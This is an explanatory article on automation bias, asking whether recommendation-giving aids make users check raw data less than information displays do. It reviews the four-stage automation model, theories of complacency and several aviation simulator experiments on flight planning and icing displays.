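# Automation bias with decision aids and information aids: why users stop checking the environment

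## Two kinds of automated aid and two kinds of user error

Automation bias is using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, became interested in it when computers began to plan routes, monitor systems and diagnose faults in airliner cockpits. The aviation industry and its safety agencies had pushed for these aids to reduce human error. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on five studies, Skitka grants that such aids are generally accurate but argues that they create new types of error when people rely on them indiscriminately.

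Aids differ in how much of the thinking they take over. A car navigation unit can show a map with the traffic marked in colours, which leaves the driver to choose a route. It can also use the same map and traffic data to give a spoken instruction, such as to turn left in 200 metres, which the driver only has to follow or reject.

A common view in human factors is that the instruction is the riskier of the two when the data are wrong, because a driver who receives it relies more on the unit and looks less at the road. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on the subject in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites that review for the finding that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends specific actions instead of merely supporting analysis.

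### The four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the source of much of the vocabulary for this difference. It gives a simple account of how a person gets from noticing something to acting on it, in four parts that a machine can take over separately: information acquisition (sensing and registering data), information analysis (combining the data, drawing inferences, predicting), decision selection (choosing among possible actions) and action implementation (carrying out the choice).

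| Stage | What the navigation unit does | What remains for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Shows the car's position and the surrounding streets | Judging the traffic, choosing a route, driving |
| Information analysis | Colours the congested streets and estimates the delay on each | Choosing a route, driving |
| Decision selection | Gives the instruction to turn left | Accepting or rejecting the instruction, driving |
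| Action implementation | Steers the car through the turn | Supervising |

Information automation covers acquisition and analysis. It gathers, filters or integrates data and leaves the choice of action to the user. Decision automation begins with decision selection, recommending or selecting an action with or without the user's approval. Either kind can also include action implementation. Cruise control involves no automated decision because the driver chooses the speed it holds, while a car that chooses a turn and makes it is a strong form of decision automation.

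Within each stage the machine can do more or less of the work. Parasuraman and colleagues call these gradations levels, and for decision selection they use a ten-step scale from Sheridan's earlier work. At the bottom the computer offers no help. Higher up it offers a complete set of alternatives, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one. Above that it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, then carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At the top it acts without regard to the person. The information stages have levels too. A display can highlight the important items and leave everything else visible, or it can filter out the rest. Information automation can therefore also cut a user off from the evidence, even though it recommends nothing.

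A system has a level of automation at each of the four stages, which complicates any comparison between the two kinds of aid. A unit that gives turn instructions also acquires and analyses data to produce them. An experimenter can add the instructions to the map or replace the map with them. Replacing the map gives the driver a recommendation but also removes information, and either could cause a change in behaviour.

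Regulators have adopted parts of the scheme but do not always separate the two kinds of aid in the same way. According to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used the four stages to classify its "Level 1" applications of AI. In a later paper, EASA defines Level 0 as "non-decisional information automation", which has no link to decision-making, and Level 1 as AI that supports a person's information acquisition, analysis or decision-making. The traffic map and the turn instruction would both fit the wording of Level 1, so a reader cannot tell from a product's EASA level which kind of aid it is.

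The model also has critics. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail in real life. They object to using the stages to predict behaviour. The stages are still useful for classifying machine functions, but experiments have to determine whether users behave differently with information aids than with decision aids.

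### Three cases at the boundary

Some aids are hard to classify. An oil-pressure light on a dashboard reports a state of the engine, so by that measure it is information automation. But an engineer chose the threshold at which the light comes on, and a driver may read an unlit lamp as permission to keep driving. Many alarms also do more than report a state. In Skitka's first study, the "Automated Monitoring Aid" notified participants of events and recommended specific courses of action, which makes it decision automation despite its name. A workable test is whether the message names a state, such as "oil pressure low", or an action, such as "stop the engine".

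That test can mislead when a diagnosis leaves only one reasonable action. Suppose a screen at a junction with a single other exit reads "Road closed ahead". The message counts as information automation because it names a state, but it probably affects the driver much as a recommendation would. An experiment that compared it with "Road closed ahead, turn left" would be a poor test of whether recommendations change behaviour, since both groups would in effect have received one. Finding no difference between the groups would be little evidence that recommendations have no effect.

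American medical regulators have met the same difficulty. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives guidance on the subject in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under one of its criteria, the software has to support a clinician's judgement without directing it. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), both the 2022 and the 2026 versions exclude software that provides a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". That phrase groups a specific diagnosis with a treatment order, whereas the four-stage model would separate them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the agency will now exercise "enforcement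 discretion" over software that gives a single output where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. The 2022 version had seemed to require a list of options, which developers found difficult to supply in clinical practice.

Lists are also hard to classify. CITI Program's summary of the guidance includes prioritized lists of treatment or diagnostic options, along with drug interaction alerts, among the examples that typically count as support for a clinician's decision. On the ten-step scale, however, a short list of options is already a low level of decision automation. The order of the list probably matters more than its length. A navigation unit that lists three routes with the fastest at the top recommends the fastest, and a driver in a hurry can take it without reading the others. If the unit lists the routes alphabetically with their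 travel times, it recommends nothing and the driver has to compare them. A ranked list is therefore a weak form of decision automation, while an unranked list with the relevant data is hard to tell from an information display. The FDA's distinction determines which software legally counts as a device, and users may change their habits at a different point.

### Automation bias, omission errors and commission errors

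Later authors still quote the definition from *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in which pilots flew scenarios that gave them opportunities for automation-related errors. The paper defines automation bias as the omission and commission errors that result when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a good enough answer most of the time.

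*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), an experiment on biased hiring software, uses slightly different wording from Mosier's group. It describes the bias as the tendency to take the shortcut and the errors as the results of that tendency. Separating the two is clearer because a person can go for months without checking an aid before it makes a mistake that exposes the habit.

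Both wordings imply that the user can consult something other than the aid. Raw data are the evidence about the environment that a user can consult independently of the aid's output, such as gauges, the radar picture, a medical scan, or the view through the windscreen. Verification means checking the aid's output against raw data before acting on it.

The navigation unit can lead its driver into either error. Suppose the city has made Mill Street one-way since the map was last updated. The unit directs the driver to turn into Mill Street, and the driver does so despite a no-entry sign in plain view at the corner. This is a commission error, in which the user follows an aid's wrong output although available evidence contradicts it. Now suppose a burst water main has closed the road ahead. A roadside sign announces the closure, but the unit has no record of it and gives no new instruction,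 so the driver carries on as far as the barrier. This is an omission error, in which the user fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not flag it.

Both definitions require contradicting evidence to be present. Jovchevski and colleagues say that a pilot who follows an automated navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the flight instruments may be showing automation bias. If no contrary evidence was available, the pilot was misled by a faulty machine, and the term does not apply. They would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. In the one-way street example, it therefore matters whether the sign was visible and whether the driver had time to read it.

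The word "because" in the definition of an omission error also needs care, since people miss roadside boards even without a navigation unit. To attribute a missed board to the unit, we need to know how often drivers without one miss it. Skitka built this comparison into her first study, in which one group worked with the monitoring aid and another without it, and both met the same six events for which no prompt appeared.

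Drivers can make both errors with a map and no spoken instructions. A map that shows Mill Street as open in both directions can lead a driver to plan a route through it, and a map that omits the closure can lead a driver to the barrier. The dispute is over how often this happens with each kind of aid, and a careless method of counting errors can decide the result in advance. Skitka's definition of a commission error refers to following "an automated directive or warning", so an information display that issues neither can hardly produce one, and decision automation will appear worse whatever its users do. A fair comparison counts the same wrong act in both groups, in this case the turn into Mill Street.

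Complacency, which is easy to confuse with these errors, means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. It is a pattern of attention, so a driver who stops reading road signs in an unfamiliar city may be complacent even on a day when every instruction is correct. Checking only occasionally is not complacent if the navigation unit is almost never wrong and a mistake adds two minutes to the trip. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the user's attention. They treat complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and their attentional explanation is one of several proposed.

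Terms such as these can imply a cause as well as describe behavior. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to "over-reliance" for this reason. Drawing on the literature and a health care case of their own, they argue that diverse mechanisms lie behind errors made with computer support, and that the term encourages remedies, such as training or new procedures, that do not address all of the causes. The same problem applies to "automation bias", since the 1998 definition includes a cause (the shortcut) along with the errors. Counting errors in an experiment does not by itself show that the shortcut produced them.

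### The error claim and the looking claim

The statement that decision automation makes people stop checking combines two claims. The error claim is that, when the aid is wrong, users make more errors with decision automation than with information automation. The looking claim is that they make more errors because they look less at the environment.

To test the error claim, an experimenter gives some people a recommendation and others an information display, exposes both groups to the same events and the same underlying fault, and counts the wrong actions. Testing the looking claim also requires recording which raw data people consult, for example with an eye tracker or by making them open each item on a screen. The results must show that people with recommendations consult less raw data and that this difference accounts for their additional errors.

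A higher error count could mean that people check the raw data less often, or that they check just as often but give the data less weight. Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both people who follow a directive without verifying it and people who follow it despite contradicting indications. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the user fails to look at readily accessible evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the user is aware of the evidence but follows the aid anyway. A user might also look without seeing, an intermediate case in which they open or fixate on the relevant data without processing the content.

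The error counts in Skitka's first study don't show whether participants checked the gauges. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Those who had the monitoring aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate. Skitka scored an omission error only if a participant made no response to an event, and a commission error if the response matched the aid's wrong directive. Both scores came from button presses, so a participant who read the gauge and disbelieved it received the same score as one who never looked at it.

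Skitka then ran three scenario studies, set in an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant, to separate the two explanations. She made the automated and non-automated information equally salient, so that people's failure to look for the gauge readings would no longer be the obvious reason they followed the aid.

Researchers also cannot infer from reduced looking alone that users make more errors. Drivers with spoken instructions might look at the road less than drivers with maps and still make no more errors, if a brief glance at each junction is enough to notice a no-entry sign.

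How a designer should respond depends on which explanation is right. One driver who turns into Mill Street may never have looked at the corner, and a larger sign might have stopped that driver. Another may have seen the sign and assumed the unit had newer information. A larger sign would not have helped the second driver, who needed a reason to doubt the unit, such as the date of its last map update.

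## Theories of why a recommendation replaces checking

One theory may not explain both the driver who never looked at the corner of Mill Street and the driver who read the no-entry sign and overruled it. Mosier and Skitka suggested three causes in 1996: people save themselves mental effort, they treat the machine as an authority, or they feel less responsible for a result they share with it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) included these causes in a broader account of why people rely on aids too much or too little. Later theories focus on attention, and some researchers doubt that a user who seldom checks is making a mistake.

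### Effort, authority and responsibility

Psychologists call people "cognitive misers" because they often take mental shortcuts. A recommendation is a very convenient shortcut because a user who adopts it can skip gathering and weighing the data. Dzindolet and colleagues say that at the extreme, the user adopts the aid's answer at once, while in milder cases the user still thinks about the problem but gives the answer too much weight. They cite a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

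An information display leaves more of the decision to the user than a decision aid does. A driver with a traffic map still has to compare the streets before choosing one, so the effort account predicts less checking with decision aids. It also predicts that this gap will grow when effort becomes more burdensome, which according to Dzindolet's group happens when people are tired, bored or busy with other tasks. But a display that has already combined the data also saves effort. A driver can accept a street's green colour as easily as a spoken instruction, so the predicted gap is small for heavily processed displays.

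Dzindolet's group tested the idea with about 200 photographs of terrain, half of which contained a camouflaged soldier. Participants saw each one for three quarters of a second. Before they answered, a "contrast detector" indicated whether a soldier was present, and it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants erred 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, and the pattern held at all three levels of reliability. Someone who ignored the detector would have erred about equally often in both cases, unless the detector was wrong more often on the harder photographs.

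In related studies, participants answered first and then saw the detector's verdict. They then chose whether their payment would depend on their own answers or the detector's. Among those who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81% still chose their own. Dzindolet's group infer that the shortcut operates only when the advice comes before the user's decision. However, these studies measured a choice about payment, while the studies that gave the advice first measured errors on single photographs. Neither measured checking, since the photograph disappeared after the same short time whatever the detector announced, so the results concern how much weight people give to advice.

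According to the authority account, users skip checking because they believe the machine's judgment is better than their own. Dzindolet's group told some participants that the detector would help them and others that a previous participant would, and warned both groups that the helper was imperfect. On average, people expected about 14 errors in 200 from the detector and about 46 from the person. Guessing would produce 100. If such beliefs cause over-reliance, people should follow a machine's recommendation more readily than the same recommendation from a human. The effort account predicts no such difference, because advice from either source saves the same work.

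The authority account also gives less reason to expect a difference between the two kinds of aid. A driver who thinks the navigation unit has the city's latest data should believe its map as readily as its instruction. Decision aids would do worse only if giving a recommendation made the machine seem more expert. The authority account does fit the driver who read the sign and turned anyway. The effort account explains this case poorly because the driver had already looked.

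Judging by the 81% result, a high opinion of the machine is not enough to make people rely on it. Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people compare how good they think the aid is with how good they think they are, and that they tend to overrate themselves. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants explained that they trusted the aid less than their own judgement. On this view, people rely more on a more reliable aid only once they believe it is better than they are.

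The responsibility account comes from research on groups. People often put in less work when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1982 experiment by Harkins and Petty, members of nine-person groups thought of fewer uses for a knife than people working alone. The difference disappeared when the object was a detached doorknob, which is harder to find uses for. One interpretation is that people loaf when they feel dispensable, and that a hard task makes every contribution seem necessary. A user who regards a computer as a team-mate may loaf in the same way.

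The responsibility account predicts less checking with decision aids because they can nearly finish the job without the user, whereas information aids cannot. The effort account makes the same prediction, but the responsibility account suggests a different remedy. Holding users accountable for the outcome should restore their checking even if the work becomes no easier. Dzindolet's group caution that when one person works with one computer, others can usually tell who did what, which removes a common cause of loafing.

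They also predict that high stakes will reduce over-reliance, perhaps to nothing among soldiers in combat, and mention Gulf War soldiers who reported turning their automated systems off. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. But these findings don't show whether a real penalty for error would reduce the bias, so the prediction about combat remains open.

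### The attentional account

Before 2010, researchers mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both by where users direct their attention, and they describe a sequence of steps that can end in an error.

The sequence starts with complacency potential, a person's readiness to monitor a particular system less attentively. It depends partly on the person, including their attitudes to technology and confidence in their own ability. It also depends on how reliable and consistent the system is and how much of the work it does. The potential is only a disposition, so a driver who has it may still watch the road closely on an empty street.

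When other tasks compete for attention, the disposition becomes an attentional bias, and the user attends less to the raw data and more to those tasks or the aid's output. The user may consult the data less often, or may look at it without taking it in. Either way, the user begins to lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. A driver in this state might not know whether the last two streets were one-way.

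As long as the aid is correct, the loss has no visible effect. An omission or commission error follows only if the aid fails.

The outcome of relying on an aid affects how closely the user checks it next time, through two feedback loops. In the first, which Parasuraman and Manzey liken to "learned carelessness", the user neglects the raw data, nothing bad happens, and the user becomes more willing to neglect them again. In the second, the user experiences a failure, trusts the aid less and monitors it more closely. An aid that is right 99 times in 100 gives the user 99 experiences that encourage carelessness for each one that could correct it. A failure can correct it only if the user notices. A driver who takes a wrong turn and arrives only slightly late may count the trip as another success.

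Some older evidence fits this account. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which participants did two flight tasks by hand while automation handled a third, a monitoring task. Participants relied on the automation too much when its reliability stayed constant, whether at 87.5% or at 56.25%. When its reliability alternated between the two values every ten minutes, they relied on it appropriately. A second study found no over-reliance among people who had only the automated task to watch. The authority account does not easily explain the over-reliance at 56.25%, because people have little reason to regard an aid that fails almost half the time as an expert.

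Lee and Moray's work with a simulated orange juice plant in the early 1990s gives less support to the correcting loop. Participants could easily switch each of three subsystems between manual and automatic control, but they rarely did so within a session, even after a fault. However, the faults occurred under both kinds of control, so participants may not have blamed the automation.

A simpler learning process might explain the same findings. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer simulation in which simple linked units learn from experience. The simulation reproduced the basic decline in monitoring and the effects of variable reliability, task complexity, and periodically returning control to the operator. These findings therefore do not establish that attitudes such as trust are a necessary part of the explanation.

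The attentional account predicts more neglect with decision automation than with information automation, because the potential for complacency rises with the amount of work the aid does. But it allows for neglect with information automation too. A driver whose map has always been accurate can become complacent in the same way and stop reading street signs, even if the map never gives an instruction.

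Parasuraman and Manzey's model excludes the forms of automation bias that do not arise from attention, such as discounting evidence that the user has read and understood. It covers the driver who never looked at the sign and the one who looked without seeing it. The authority account remains the better candidate for explaining the driver who read the sign but decided that the unit was more likely to be right.

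### Whether rare checking is a mistake

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. An operator has several things to watch and can't look at them all at once. If one of them rarely fails, it is sensible to check it rarely, and an operator who does so will sometimes miss a failure. A miss therefore doesn't by itself show complacency, because the operator may have been right to look elsewhere.

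One proposal is to judge operators by their sampling, or how often they look at each source of information. The researcher first works out the best rate for each source, given how quickly it changes and how serious it would be to miss an event. An operator who samples less often than that is complacent, and one who samples more often is too sceptical. An operator who samples at the best rate is neither, even if they miss something.

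Users may still be complacent even if this objection is correct, but anyone who claims they are must state a normative rate, the rate at which users ought to check, and compare their behaviour with it. The definition of complacency already implies this comparison, and experimenters have since measured users' sampling against such standards.

Models of eye movements use much the same ingredients. The best known in this field is SEEV, which Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, used to predict when pilots would overlook unexpected events. Its name lists four influences on where a person looks next:

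- Salience is how much an area stands out from its background.
- Effort is the work of moving attention there, which increases with distance.
- Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that something new will appear there, and depends on how often the area changes.
- Value is the priority of the task that the area serves, multiplied by the area's relevance to that task.

Salience, expectancy and value attract the eye, and effort holds it back. The model weights the four terms and adds them:

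attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value

According to Wickens and colleagues, SEEV accounted for more than 90% of the variance in how pilots divided their looking time in simulated light aircraft, and for 75% in a simulated Boeing 747.

A recommendation can change several SEEV terms at once. If the aid is usually right, the user expects no surprises in the raw data, so expectancy falls. The data also become less relevant to the user's immediate task, which is now to accept or reject an answer. A bright message may attract the eye to itself. With an information display, the user still needs the contents to make a choice, so their value stays high. The display may still draw the eye away from other evidence, such as the view outside, so the case for information automation under SEEV is clearest when the display shows the raw data themselves.

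Wickens's group also pooled 25 flight simulator studies to see how often pilots missed unusual events, such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, and 23% when an earlier surprise had alerted them. An extended version of the model counts an event as missed if the simulated eye does not reach it within 7.5 seconds. When the researchers set expectancy to zero for first surprises, the model correctly predicted more misses for first surprises than for later ones, but it underestimated the difference. Across six conditions, its predicted miss rates correlated with the observed rates at 0.73.

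These results show that low expectancy can explain much of why pilots miss an event, without assuming that they are lazy or in awe of machines. However, more of the first-surprise studies used a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the path to fly. Pilots with that display missed 55% of the highly surprising events outside, against 33% without it, so the display probably explains part of the gap between 50% and 23%. The extended model is also limited because it equates noticing with moving the eye to the right place in time, so it cannot represent a pilot who looks at an event but doesn't notice it.

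### What a check is worth

The rational objection becomes more definite with numbers. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Suppose that an operator in a control room receives a series of recommendations. Acting on a wrong one costs 100 points. A check against the gauges catches 90% of wrong recommendations and costs 3 points in time and effort. If the aid's reliability is *r*, a check saves on average:

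(1 − *r*) × 0.9 × 100 = 90 × (1 − *r*) points

Checking is worthwhile when this saving is greater than 3, which means 1 − *r* > 3/90, or a reliability below about 96.7%.

Now suppose the operator instead has an information display, which shows the gauge readings and recommends nothing. The operator has to read them anyway to choose an action, so most of the work of checking is already done, and the extra effort falls to 1 point. Checking is now worthwhile when 1 − *r* is greater than 1/90, which means reliability below about 98.9%.

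| Reliability of the aid | Average saving from a check | Net gain if a check costs 3 | Net gain if a check costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.0 | +6.0 | +8.0 |
| 95% | 4.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| 98% | 1.8 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| 99.5% | 0.45 | −2.55 | −0.55 |

When the aid is right between 96.7% and 98.9% of the time, an operator who wants only to lose as few points as possible will check with the information display but not with the recommendations. At 98%, following every recommendation unchecked loses an average of 2 points a case. Checking every one loses 3.2, made up of 3 points for the check and 0.2 for the errors it fails to catch. The operator therefore carries out every wrong recommendation. An experimenter would record more commission errors and less looking with recommendations than with the information display, so both the error claim and the looking claim would be true of someone who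 had calculated perfectly. The operator's habit would still count as automation bias, but not as complacency.

The calculation assumes that the information display makes the operator read the raw data. If the display shows only a computed status, such as "pressure normal", the operator has not seen the gauges, so a check takes 3 points again and the advantage disappears. The same happens if the operator glances at the readings without taking them in.

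The example also assumes that errors are equally harmful and the catch rate is the same with both aids, and that the operator knows how reliable the aid is. This last condition is hard to meet, because someone who never checks may not find out that an aid has dropped from 99% to 94%. An occasional check is therefore more useful than the table indicates, since the user learns something about later cases as well as the present one.

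Formal models disagree about how far people should adjust their checking to an aid's reliability. *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018) modelled how people might search for information and reach decisions when the information's reliability varies, and concluded that it makes sense to adapt the strategy to the reliability. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out the optimal way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and found that the best strategy was the same at every level of reliability. When applied to earlier data, its model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but improved over time, which, according to the paper, is inconsistent with complacency. The optimal rate of checking depends on the task and on the penalties the modeller includes,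 so two researchers can disagree about whether the same operator is complacent.

If people skipped checking mainly because of the effort involved, making the evidence easier to inspect should help them catch more of an aid's mistakes. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. On each of 120 missions, 193 participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles with advice from a recommender that was correct on either 65% or 90% of missions. All participants saw a comparison of the vehicles, and half also saw how the recommender had calculated its scores. Without this extra detail, participants rejected good advice more often when the recommender was less reliable. The detail eliminated that difference, but it did not reduce the tendency to accept bad advice from the more reliable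 recommender. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people may monitor and verify highly reliable advice less. An explanation does not help a user who has stopped looking, even if it would take little effort to read.

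## Experiments that compare recommendations with information displays

Most theories of reliance predict that people will neglect the raw data more when an aid makes a recommendation than when it only displays information. Crocoll and Coury made an early comparison of the two kinds of aid in *Status or Recommendation* (1990). Their participants identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. Some received status information about each aircraft, some a recommended response, and some both.

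When the aids misreported the aircraft's status or recommended the wrong response, accuracy fell more among people who received a recommendation than among people who received only the status information.

Giving some participants both the recommendation and the status information was a good idea, because any extra errors they made were then more likely to come from the recommendation itself than from missing information. Later experimenters did not always include this condition, which makes some of their results harder to interpret.

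### Flight plans from a computer

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave everyone the same information and varied how much of the planning the computer did. Thirty airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially, had to decide whether to change an aircraft's route in mid-flight. All of them could call up maps of the current and forecast weather, and the computer estimated the time and fuel that each route would take. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the system:

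- In the sketching version, the pilot drew possible routes on the map and the computer filled in details such as altitude and fuel.
- In the constraints version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. It assumed that the pilot wanted no turbulence and no precipitation.

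The first case shows how the versions changed the order of a pilot's thinking. A line of thunderstorms lay across the route of a flight from Portland. One pilot with the sketching version studied the radar and the weather fronts, drew a northern and a southern route, and chose the northern one because it was shorter. A pilot with the constraints version looked at the radar and decided to go north before he asked the computer for a route. He said its answer was "about what I would have in mind". A pilot with the automatic version had a northern route on the screen from the start, and he began by comparing its estimated time with the original plan's.

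In the third case, the computer recommended a poor route. The weather data were sound, but the computer treated the forecast as certain and made no allowance for a storm moving differently than predicted. Any experienced pilot knows that forecasts are uncertain and could have rejected the route for that reason. Layton and colleagues included the case to find out whether pilots with the automatic version would neglect this knowledge. Dzindolet and colleagues reported that this poor plan narrowed many pilots' search for alternatives.

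All the pilots worked through the cases in the same order, so those with the automatic version had seen only two earlier proposals, both good, when they met the poor one. Two is probably too few to produce learned carelessness. The timing seems a better explanation, since the proposal arrived before the pilot had formed a view of the problem. This agrees with what Dzindolet's group inferred from the camouflaged-soldier experiments.

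The study is weaker as a comparison of two faulty aids. Pilots with the sketching version received no proposal, so they had no wrong output to follow. Pilots with the constraints version could presumably have got the same poor route, but only by asking for one with no turbulence and no precipitation. The experiment therefore measured what happens when a bad recommendation is added to good information, which is common in practice, but not how people respond when the information itself is false.

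*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a companion report, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help crews plan routes. It also aimed to find out when a computer's suggestions help planners and when they do harm.

### Icing displays in a flight simulator

Sarter and Schroeder compared faulty information with faulty recommendations in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Their experiment was part of a project to build a "smart icing system" for aircraft. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the system, which would estimate how ice was affecting an aircraft's performance and report the estimate to the crew.

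The location of the ice determines what the pilot should do. Ice on the wings can make them stall, or lose lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, can make the tailplane stall instead. The nose then drops and the pilot has to pull it up. A pilot who mistakes one stall for the other can make it worse.

Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 simulated instrument approaches, in which radio beams guide the aircraft down to the runway. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight, and nowhere in the remaining four. The motion simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that a pilot would feel in real icing.

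The baseline group had no aid, the status group had a display showing where the ice was, and the command group had one showing the appropriate response. Both displays were right 70% of the time. Sarter and Schroeder also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice began to form, and whether the autopilot was on.

In this experiment a wrong status display reported the wrong ice location, and a wrong command display recommended a response that did not suit the actual condition. Bragg and colleagues give these stall rates:

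| Information from the aid | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| None (baseline group) | 30.00% |
| Accurate | 18.08% |
| Inaccurate | 88.89% |

These figures are not broken down by display. Bragg and colleagues report that accurate information improved performance with both displays, and that inaccurate information reduced it below the baseline with both. Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was especially harmful with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The rise from 30% to 88.89% is therefore evidence that inaccurate aids in general do harm, but it does not measure the difference between recommendations and information.

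The rates can also be used to estimate how reliable such an aid has to be before it prevents more stalls than it causes. If *r* is the share of approaches on which the aid is right, the expected stall rate is:

18.08% × *r* + 88.89% × (1 − *r*)

At the experiment's reliability of 70%, this comes to 39.3%, which is worse than the 30% for pilots with no aid. The two rates are equal at a reliability of about 83%. This estimate assumes that the approaches with wrong information were no harder than the others and that pilots would respond to errors in the same way if errors were rarer. The second assumption is doubtful. If pilots grow less watchful as an aid improves, each remaining error is more likely to cause a stall, and the aid must be more reliable to match having no aid.

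#### Whether the pilots could have known better

The pilots could check whether an aid was wrong mainly by feeling whether the airframe or the controls were shaking. Many pilots may not know how to use such cues. Bragg and colleagues describe a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93% of respondents relied mainly on looking for ice, although parts of the aircraft, such as the tailplane, are not always visible from the cockpit. Respondents also had gaps and misconceptions in their knowledge of icing. Only 386 of the 6,407 pilots who were sent the survey replied, so their answers may not be typical.

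The baseline group's results are a reason to doubt that the pilots who stalled were simply misled by a faulty instrument. Baseline pilots had only the physical cues and the ordinary instruments, yet they avoided a stall 70% of the time. Pilots with a wrong aid had the same cues but avoided a stall only 11% of the time. The cues were imperfect but usable, and the wrong aid led many pilots to discount them or fail to work out what they meant.

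Learned carelessness is again a poor explanation, because the pilots had frequent reminders that the aid could fail. An aid that is right 70% of the time will be wrong about six times in 20 approaches, and a stall is hard to overlook. The pilots also had little time, and would have had to check a diagnosis while flying the aircraft close to the ground. Under that pressure, it may be reasonable to follow an aid that is right more often than not, even without trusting it very much.

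The experimenters chose the 70% figure, which does not reflect how well the real system worked. In computer simulations of level flight, the project's neural network very rarely made large errors in estimating how severe the icing was. Bragg and colleagues warn that this accuracy depended on a precise model of the forces on the control surfaces, which might not be available in practice. Even so, a working system would probably fail less often than the experimental one, and its pilots would be less prepared for a failure.

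#### Which display to choose

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, suggested that the choice depends on the situation. A command display may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action. A status display may be better when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences.

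These conditions can conflict. For example, a stall close to the ground is urgent, but a wrong response to it can be fatal. The choice then depends on how much time the recommendation saves and how often it is wrong. The experiment cannot settle this because it tested only one level of reliability.

#### The follow-up experiment

In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter returned to the icing problem in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. They argued that users usually know only an aid's overall reliability, which makes it hard to decide whether to follow it in a particular case. They therefore tested a display that continually updated the system's estimate of how well it could do the task.

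Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw its current confidence. Pilots with the confidence display had fewer stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more closely.

This information might help users decide when to check. Suppose an aid is right in 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Users who know only that it is right 70% of the time overall have to treat every case alike, but if they can tell the cases apart, they can follow the aid in the easy ones and save their effort for checking the hard ones. The benefit depends on whether the aid's confidence is lower when it is wrong. High confidence in a wrong answer would give users another reason not to check.

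The experiment supports the confidence display over a single reliability figure. It had no group without an aid, so it cannot show that pilots with the display did better than they would have done alone. Some later tests of confidence displays have been less encouraging.

McGuirl and Sarter did not find the difference between status and command displays that Sarter and Schroeder had reported. This is important because the two experiments were similar. Both tested pilots in moving simulators with an icing aid. In both, a wrong status display showed the wrong location for the ice, and a wrong command display recommended the wrong response. McGuirl and Sarter's later experiment also had larger groups.

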